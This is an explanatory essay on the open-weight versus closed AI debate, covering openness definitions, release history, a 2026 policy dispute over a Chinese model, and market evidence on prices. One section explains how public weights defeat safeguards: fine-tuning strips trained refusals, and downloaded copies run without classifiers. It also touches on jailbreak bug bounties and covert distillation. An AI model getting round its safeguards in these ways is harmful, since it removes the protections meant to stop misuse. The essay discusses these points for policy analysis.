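# Can the dispute over open and proprietary AI models end in a balanced consensus?

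## What do "open" and "closed" mean for an AI model?

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by running a training program on an enormous amount of text, images and other data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers post the weights online for anyone to download, a practice usually called "open". Others keep them on their own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, which is usually called "closed" or "proprietary". Companies, researchers and governments have argued for years about which practice better serves innovation, competition, transparency and safety. Part of the argument is about words, because "open" covers several arrangements that give outsiders very different powers.

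The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), sorts a model's components into weights, training data, and the code for preparing the data and running the training. The Initiative is a non-profit that campaigns for open-source software and maintains its standard definition. With the weights, an organisation can run the model on its own hardware, keep its private data in-house and adjust the model to its own needs. To find out what the model learned from, it also needs the training data, which an auditor can check for bias, copyrighted books, or the answers to a test that the model later passed.

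The training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training. Someone with the data, the code and a lot of computing power can retrain the model with one thing changed. Researchers did something close to this with Olmo, a language model from the American research institute Ai2. They added new information to the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. The remaining part is documentation, which includes a technical report, a "model card" with intended uses, test results and known risks, and a "data card" that summarises the dataset. Documentation is easy to publish but hard to check without the other parts.

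Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma give a longer list in *Untangling AI Openness*. They count eight components, including the computing hardware, the standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model, and the records of how it performs in use. They criticize policymakers in Washington and Brussels for treating openness as a property of the weights alone. That criticism is fair for transparency policy, but it matters less for misuse, since the weights and some standard software are enough to run a model and to change it.

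### From internal use to full publication

A model is most closed when only its developer can use it. Before Anthropic, a company that sells access to closed models, announced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its scientists had used the model to design proteins and carry out more than a week of genomics research. A developer can keep a model at this stage permanently, in which case outsiders know only what the developer chooses to tell them.

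Hosted access is the usual commercial arrangement. Paying customers can use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched the same day, but every request goes to servers where Anthropic sets the rules.

Under structured access, approved people may use or inspect a model on set conditions, often with fewer restrictions than the public faces. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at first Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For the newer version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life-science researchers can apply for the advanced capabilities through two verification programmes.

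When a developer makes a model's weights available to download, it hands over the model itself. Such open-weight models include GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, according to AI Central's June 2026 newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. At the common size of two bytes per weight, that is roughly 1.5 terabytes. Someone who can download GLM-5 may still be unable to run it, because that takes a cluster of specialised chips, either owned or rented from a company.

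Olmo is at the most open end of the spectrum. Ai2 publishes the model's weights, training data, training code, evaluation methods and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from earlier in training.

### Why "open source" is often the wrong name

Olmo is the only model above that counts as open source under the definition that the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer need not publish all of the data, but it must share what it can legally pass on. It must also list whatever is public or for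 sale, with directions for getting it, and describe the rest, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a matching dataset from its own files.

That exemption immediately drew criticism. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition of open source that lets developers withhold the data makes no sense. He suspected that the Initiative had given in to companies that want both corporate secrecy and the open-source label.

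In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data, and that requiring all of it would limit open-source AI to the small amount of data that can be freely shared, with little room for medicine. The point about medicine is strong. Schneier's case is stronger on the freedom to study, where the Initiative itself grants that training data is important. His suspicion of capture fits badly with the results of volunteers' tests of the definition on existing models, in which Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral all failed. The few models that passed came mostly from research groups, though Google's T5 was among them.

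The Linux Foundation, an industry-funded home for shared software projects, backs a different instrument. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a model and sort them into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", takes in the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
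- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that processed them, the intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

In *MOT*, the IBM engineer Arnaud Le Hors (2026) described what each class lets people do. Class III is enough to build a product or fine-tune the model. Class II lets outsiders check the developer's benchmark claims, and Class I lets them audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model. Everything except the raw datasets, which may have any licence, needs an open licence. If even one required Class III item has a restrictive licence, the model gets no class.

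The Open Source Initiative's test is pass-or-fail, while the framework sorts releases into classes. The Initiative describes its test as a bar laid over those classes. In practice, the bar sits between Class II and Class I. It is above Class II because the developer must publish the code that processed the training data, and below Class I because some of the data may stay private. The fit isn't exact, since a release without a model card or test results could pass the Initiative's test and still miss Class III.

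Neither scheme has settled the matter. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* concluded that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support" and that measuring a model component by component is probably better.

Llama, the model family from Facebook's owner Meta, is the best-known example of a mislabelled model. Meta has promoted it for years as open source. The public can download the weights, but Meta does not release the training data, and the licence restricts use. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose product has more than 700 million monthly users needs special permission from Meta, and nobody may use Llama 2 to train other language models (Tech Newsday, *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition*, 2023). Open-source licences may not discriminate between users or purposes. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accused Meta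 of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

Later Llama licences were stricter. In a follow-up, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objected that the newer terms shut out people in the European Union. According to a post on its forum, Europeans were still excluded from Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It would be accurate to call these models open-weight with a restrictive licence. Meta has also helped the Linux Foundation write OpenMDW, a single licence for a model's architecture, data and weights, which the foundation submitted to the Initiative for approval in August 2026, according to Open Source For You.

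### What a developer gives up by publishing

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights until it produces answers like those in the set. A law firm might do this to teach a model its house style for contracts. A popular shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the correction can consist of two narrow blocks totaling 65,536 numbers. AI Central reports that adapting a general model this way takes hours on one high-end chip.

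Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of the new model sends the existing one many questions, then trains the new model on the questions and answers. This requires access to the existing model but not to its weights, so it works on closed models too, with or without their developers' permission. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published six small models it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own large model.

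Both techniques affect safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so every copy includes the refusals, though fine-tuning can remove them. Many other safeguards work only on machines that the developer controls. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When one flags a request about hacking, or a pattern that looks like distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the classifiers on all kinds of requests, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Someone with a copy of the weights wouldn't need a jailbreak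 to get past the classifiers, because they could run the model without them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Travel with every copy, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Identity checks, usage logs, account bans | Developer's servers | Gone, since a downloaded model needs no account |
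| Watermarks added to the output | Developer's servers | Easy to leave off |
| Fixes for newly found flaws | Developer's servers | Reach only the users who choose to update |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same losses. Its account deserves some extra trust because Z.ai, which co-wrote it, publishes weights as part of its business.

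They also call open-weight release "one-directional". A developer that has kept its weights private can publish them at any time, as xAI did with Grok-1 in March 2024. A developer that has published them can take down its download page but can't remove the copies other people have made. In mid-June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5 in this way, because its weights are public. How reassuring the power to suspend a model is depends on who holds it, since customers who had built on Fable lost access for two weeks through no fault of their own. The difficulty of reversing an open release is a good reason for care before a first release, but a weaker one once a comparable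 model is already in circulation.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps, with checks in between. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, started a public controversy over release timing in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse.

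By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Both critics who thought the fuss needless and supporters who thought the caution had done little harm could take this as proof. Meanwhile, two young researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own full-size copy, showing that withholding a model delays access only until others build another.

Developers of closed models now stage their releases too. Anthropic gave a Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations in April 2026. Less than three months later, it released a version to the public with extra safeguards, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

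After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its main models to itself, and by 2022 the strongest language models were closed. Meta pushed the other way. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. That July Meta put Llama 2 up for general download. A year later came Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and which Meta presented as a match for the best closed models. (Meta's Muse Spark, of April 2026, is closed.)

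Then, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed model of the same type. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. By the end of the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that his company may have been "on the wrong side of history", as Nobel and colleagues recount. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. R1 also made the dispute partly about the rivalry between the United States and China.

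### Four aims in tension

Most parties to the dispute say they share four aims: for people to be able to build new things with AI (innovation), for no small group of companies to control it (competition), for outsiders to be able to check developers' claims (transparency), and for AI to do as little harm as possible. Sometimes one decision serves several of these aims. For example, Ai2 published Olmo's training data, which helps both researchers and auditors.

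Anthropic faced a harder choice over biology in Fable 5. The skills that help a scientist design a gene therapy can also help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5, including harmless ones. This limits harm but also slows research. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in gene therapy. At launch, biologists outside the company could get that help only by waiting for a place in a small trusted-access programme.

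## What do the two sides say, and where do they already agree?

The launch of a Chinese model on 16 July 2026 turned the argument over openness into a fight about American policy. The model, Kimi K3, was made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI and has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that people see. In Arena's general ranking for text, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

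When Moonshot launched K3, it had promised to release the model's weights but had not yet done so. It offered access for eleven days before putting the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a modified MIT licence, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 was also less cheap than its reputation suggested. Moonshot charged roughly $12 per million tokens (short pieces of text), which was closer to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models than to Moonshot's earlier discounted prices.

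### Washington considers a ban

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models before. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) describes several plans from the previous year. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left the government by July 2026.

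K3 revived the idea. The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarised in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Part of the case for action was an allegation of theft. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying Fable through covert, large-scale distillation. Moonshot denied it. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick pointed out that Fable had been public for only a short time and offline for some of it. That makes it hard to believe that Moonshot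 built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. Moonshot could still have used some of them in a last round of fine-tuning, which would take much less time.

The rest of the case was about security, and K3 was a poor example for it. On 23 July, the British and American government bodies that test AI published a joint evaluation that rated K3's hacking abilities well below those of other frontier models. Beijing also had doubts about open release. Tom Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

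After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the Trump administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for reviewing new models does not restrict open models after release, but officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Who signed the letter, and when

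Much of that outcry came in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and Microsoft both hosted. It had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Arena, whose rankings had done much for K3's reputation.

Early reports focused on which companies had not signed the letter, but most of those companies later did. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Amazon had still not signed on 27 July, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026), but it had by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft put the total at more than 270 a day later and has since closed the list, which Anthropic never signed.

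OpenAI's signature was the surprising one. Two days before the letter was released, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The company had not explained how this framework would treat open models, which made it easier for OpenAI to sign a letter defending them.

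### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether model weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army.

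His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in this respect. But he sees no use in banning American businesses from running Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

| Point | Signatories of the letter | Amodei for Anthropic |
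|---|---|---|
| Recall | Published weights are beyond the developer's control, and altered copies are hard to trace | Nobody can withdraw published weights, and monitoring their use is very difficult |
| Access and competition | Open weights widen access and create rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
| Customers' control | Organisations can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
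| A ban on open weights | Against, and against "premature restrictions" too | Against |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying | Targeted measures should stop industrial-scale operations |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers |
| Safeguards | More outside researchers means better safeguards | Doubts that this necessarily follows |
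| Mandatory testing | No request; protections should answer "real and demonstrated harms" | For all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |
| Chip controls | No request | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |
| Public support | More computing power for startups and researchers, and shared datasets and tools | No request |

The two documents have more in common than the dispute suggested. Neither side wants a ban, and neither denies that publication is irreversible.

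The two sides agree less about distillation than they seem to, because neither document defines the difference between proper and improper use. Kratsios defended distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios understood the administration to count fraudulent accounts, evasive access and breaches of an American company's terms as theft. Treating breaches of terms as theft would give closed developers a lot of power, since they write the terms. Masnick rejects the word "theft". He compares distillation to reading and finds the complaint odd from companies that trained their own models on whatever text they could get.

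The two sides disagree about attackers and defenders partly because they have different attacks in mind. The signatories' argument is about cybersecurity, where defenders can use a capable model to find and repair flaws. Amodei's example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case. Both could be right, in which case openness would be good for cybersecurity and bad for biosecurity.

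Amodei believes the parties are close to a consensus on testing, and there is some evidence for this. Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded and federally overseen body to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding, as Axios recounted in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google then signed the letter, so it evidently saw no conflict between the letter and Hassabis's proposal.

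The two sides do not agree on what the law should require of companies. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

### What each company sells

Axios argued in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights, and for many of the signatories it does. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every popular model, whoever makes it. It also plans to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open-weight models, according to Lv's Chinese-language article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026), whose title translates in part as "Why are OpenAI and Anthropic silent?" Nvidia would lose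 customers under chip controls on China, which may be one reason the letter doesn't mention such controls.

Microsoft rents out computing power and is OpenAI's largest shareholder, so it can profit from both open and proprietary models, and open ones protect it from depending on a single supplier. Google also sells access to both its own closed models and other companies' open ones, and it publishes an open-weight family called Gemma, as The Decoder noted in *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Meta's free Llama models made it harder for rivals to charge high prices.

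The coding company Replit builds its service on other developers' models and would like them to be cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups, most of which could never afford to train a large model.

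Moonshot gives K3's weights away and also sells access to the model. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, told GZERO Media in *Open vs. closed* that such a company benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself". That is especially useful to a company trying to catch up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to lose from a free model that is nearly as good as theirs. Both sell access to closed models and are preparing to go public. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never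 advocated a ban on open weights. The Times report and Amodei's reply can both be true, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation restrict Chinese rivals but leave open weights legal.

Amodei deserves some credit for opposing a ban that he concedes would protect American AI companies from competition. But his preferred measures would hold back many of the same competitors, which is Masnick's main complaint.

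The commercial explanation fits OpenAI less well, since it signed a letter defending models that undercut its own. Forlini suggests that after Washington forced Fable off the market, OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may sell. That may be right, but if a company's interests can explain signing the letter as easily as refusing to, they are a poor guide to whether its arguments are right.

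### Views from outside the industry

Some researchers depend on open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Campaigners for full openness, such as the Open Source Initiative, think the letter doesn't go far enough, because it does not call on developers to publish their training data or code.

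Other people worry more about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg makes the same argument, but unlike Seger, he has models to promote.

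A third group starts from the risks. Many of the experts in the MIT Technology Review article favour a staged release that begins with a closed model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, open or closed, for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass into the American market. A criminal could still download a model that failed, which is the weakness Amodei saw in a ban on business use. But a company like Moonshot would have a reason to submit a model for testing before publishing it if it wanted American customers.

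AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for the opposite default, that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. It also argues that governments should weigh proven risks against benefits before calling any risk unacceptable.

### Fact, value and interest

Several of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether Moonshot distilled Fable and whether public access to a particular model will help attackers more than defenders. The answer to the second question may change from one model to the next, but the signatories and Amodei at least agree on how to find out. The signatories praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and Amodei says that testing should answer the question.

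Even with perfect tests of how much a model would help someone make a weapon, people would still disagree about how much of that risk is worth accepting for cheaper software or a wider spread of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Zuckerberg fear control by a few gatekeepers, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. People also disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Under mandatory testing, developers must test a powerful model before releasing it, whereas the default in AI Frontiers lets them publish until somebody shows that the risk is too great.

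The letter and Amodei's statement also treat American leadership as a goal, one that readers in other countries may not share. GZERO Media reported that President Xi Jinping presents China's more open approach as a fairer alternative to closed American models.

Conflicts of interest need a different remedy, because Nvidia will still want to sell more chips and Anthropic will still want to avoid cheaper rivals, whatever experiments show. Few people would accept a verdict on K3 from either company, so a tester whose income doesn't depend on the result can help.

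### Three meanings of "consensus"

The most demanding kind of consensus would be one release rule for everyone. The rule might let developers publish all weights, or forbid them to publish any model above a certain level of ability. Both sides would have to agree on the facts about attackers and defenders and on how much risk to accept. They already agree on part of such a rule, since Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but they disagree about models that have those capabilities.

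The parties could instead agree on a procedure. They would decide in advance who tests a model, for which dangers, and what happens if it fails, and they would accept the result even when they thought it wrong. Huang could still believe that openness favours defenders, which Amodei doubts. Hassabis's testing body and Amodei's mandatory tests would both be steps towards such a procedure. The hard part is including developers and governments outside the United States. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

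The two practices could also continue side by side without any agreement. Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that open and closed models will coexist like Android and Apple phones, with open models holding prices down and closed ones setting the standard for quality and safety. The market already looks a little like this, since OpenAI sells closed models and has also published the open-weight gpt-oss. Nvidia has written that "the world needs both closed and open models".

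But the comparison with phones leaves out harm to bystanders. An insecure phone mostly hurts its owner, while a model that helps someone spread a virus could hurt people who have never used AI. Even if coexistence worked well commercially for years, a single developer could then publish such a model.

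## Does openness bring more innovation and competition?

Supporters of open weights claim that open models lower prices, let more companies build products, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and stop a few companies from gaining too much power. The evidence is strong for the claim about prices but mixed for the other three, partly because free weights don't come with the chips to run them or the money to train their successors.

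### What the bond market did

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how bond investors react to new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it. In theory, people who expect AI either to make everyone far richer or to wipe out humanity have little reason to save, so they lend only at higher interest rates, and yields rise. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found the reverse, that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major model releases. Almost all the models in their study were closed. Björkegren added open ones, covering 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

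For each release he took a window from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after, and split each day's change in yield into four parts:

change in yield = normal trend + effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + noise

The effects vary by day, and their running total is the estimated movement since the window began. Fifteen days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year bonds was 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) below trend. After an open release, it was 11 to 15 points above. If open and closed releases had the same effect, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancelled out.

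Open models also tend to be weaker than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese. Björkegren sorted the releases by test score and by distance from the best model at the time, and the open ones by country, but none of these factors explained the pattern. The rise after open releases is the less certain half of the result, since in several checks he could not clearly distinguish it from the normal trend.

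The release windows also overlap. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days total about 1,460 days, roughly twice as many as the period contained, so the estimates depend on the assumption that the effects of overlapping releases simply add up. It is also unclear why investors would demand a higher yield. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest, but investors might also have expected faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. The study is weak evidence that investors think openness matters to the economy, and it doesn't show whether the effect is good.

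### Open models are cheaper, but most buyers pass them over

Prices are easier to interpret. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were about 90% cheaper than proprietary ones with the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. The paper used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both kinds of model. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives the same figure.

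The main reason is that anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in late 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3. These companies compete hard. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and only 0.9% for closed models.

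It is less clear that open models make closed ones cheaper. Most closed models keep their launch price, and Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor. The price of matching the best performance available in 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, but closed developers also compete with one another. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. And some open models, such as Moonshot's K3, are not cheap.

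The bigger puzzle is why so few buyers choose the cheaper open models. Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models handled the other fifth of the usage at about a sixth of the price, so they earned only about 4% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through the platform, while those of DeepSeek, the highest earner among the open developers, earned $76,000. Yet the open models in use scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on a test of PhD-level science questions.

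Nagle and Yue then estimated how much buyers could have saved by switching to open models. They identified closed models that were both more expensive and worse on benchmarks than an open model, and calculated the effect of moving their usage to the open one. Switching would have saved OpenRouter's customers $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving was $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, with a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion.

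That number is probably too high as an estimate of waste. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers may have good reasons which their data don't capture, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use a foreign model. If a bank's lawyers need three months to approve a Chinese model, the bank should subtract that cost from its savings. OpenRouter also carries just under 1% of the market, and its customers are mostly app developers, who can switch easily. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since other companies presumably use even fewer open models. That is plausible for usage, but companies that find switching harder would also keep less of the saving. (Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights.)

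Newer usage figures are consistent with this. Three providers handle roughly 88% of the AI that American companies use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a startup that develops open models and has an interest in reducing that share.

### What one company would pay

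Token prices leave out what it costs a company to run a model itself. Suppose a company sends a model 10 billion tokens a month and gets 1 billion back. It could pay the developer of a closed model, pay another company to host an open model, or rent a server and run the open model with its own staff.

| Option | Cost per year | How the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | $270,000 | GPT-5's price in November 2025: $1.25 per million tokens in, $10 per million out |
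| Open model from a hosting company | $27,000 | 90% less, the average discount for equal ability |
| Open model on a rented server | $410,000 | $210,000 for eight chips, $200,000 for one engineer |

The token prices and the discount come from the two studies, and the other figures are assumptions. The server has eight high-end chips at $3 an hour each, running all year. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the server can hold a model the size of GLM-5 at one byte per weight. One engineer is a low estimate for a service that has to work at night, and a backup server would add $210,000.

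On these assumptions, running the model in-house becomes cheaper than the closed model at about one and a half times the volume. It becomes cheaper than the hosting company at about fifteen times the volume, but by then one server would probably not be enough. Halving the rent for the chips wouldn't change how the three options rank on cost. So for most companies the saving comes from competition between hosts, and the reason to run a model in-house is privacy or control. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records to anyone else may be willing to pay the extra $383,000.

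The example also bears on the common objection that free weights are of little use without scarce chips and cloud services. Publishing weights moves the cost of computing from the developer to the user, as IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* notes, but the user can buy that computing from many competing companies. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Small models need even less computing. Meta released one in August (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*) that has 30 billion weights and fits on a home computer with one consumer graphics chip, according to Davison (2026, *Meta launches open AI model*).

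The objection is stronger for the largest models. K3 would not fit on the server in the example even at half a byte per weight. The hosts also need much the same chips as everyone else, so a shortage would raise all their prices.

### Who gets to build

Open weights have let more companies into the business of making and hosting models. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 creators of open models on OpenRouter by December 2025, and 10 creators of closed models, the same number as in April. Some of the 75 entered by modifying another developer's open weights instead of training a model from scratch.

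After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, many Chinese AI companies built their first models on Meta's open ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Within about two years, DeepSeek was publishing models that competed with the best American ones. This is good evidence that openness speeds up innovation, though an American official who worries about China might cite the same history as a reason to stop releasing models openly.

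The evidence is weaker for companies that build products on models. A startup can build a legal assistant or a coding tool on a closed model through a programming interface, and many have. Open weights help most when the product needs a modified model, has to work offline, or would lose money at closed-model prices. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play choose much less capable ones. A free model a year behind the frontier would work well for translation. Nobody has yet measured how many products exist only because somebody published a model's weights.

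### Dependence on one supplier

By mid-2025, about half of the companies that Demirer and colleagues studied used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those using several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage, so they were probably experimenting with the others.

Such a company is in trouble if its supplier raises prices, retires a model or loses permission to sell it. In June 2026 Washington's order forced Anthropic to cut off foreign customers. Executives told Politico that the order could undermine the government's programme to sell American AI abroad. After the order, the former American official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

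Open weights protect against this kind of loss. A company with a copy can keep using it whatever the developer does, and can switch hosts if one fails. But it needs people who can maintain the system. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, notes that a company without them has to hire a managed service, which brings back some of the dependence it was trying to escape.

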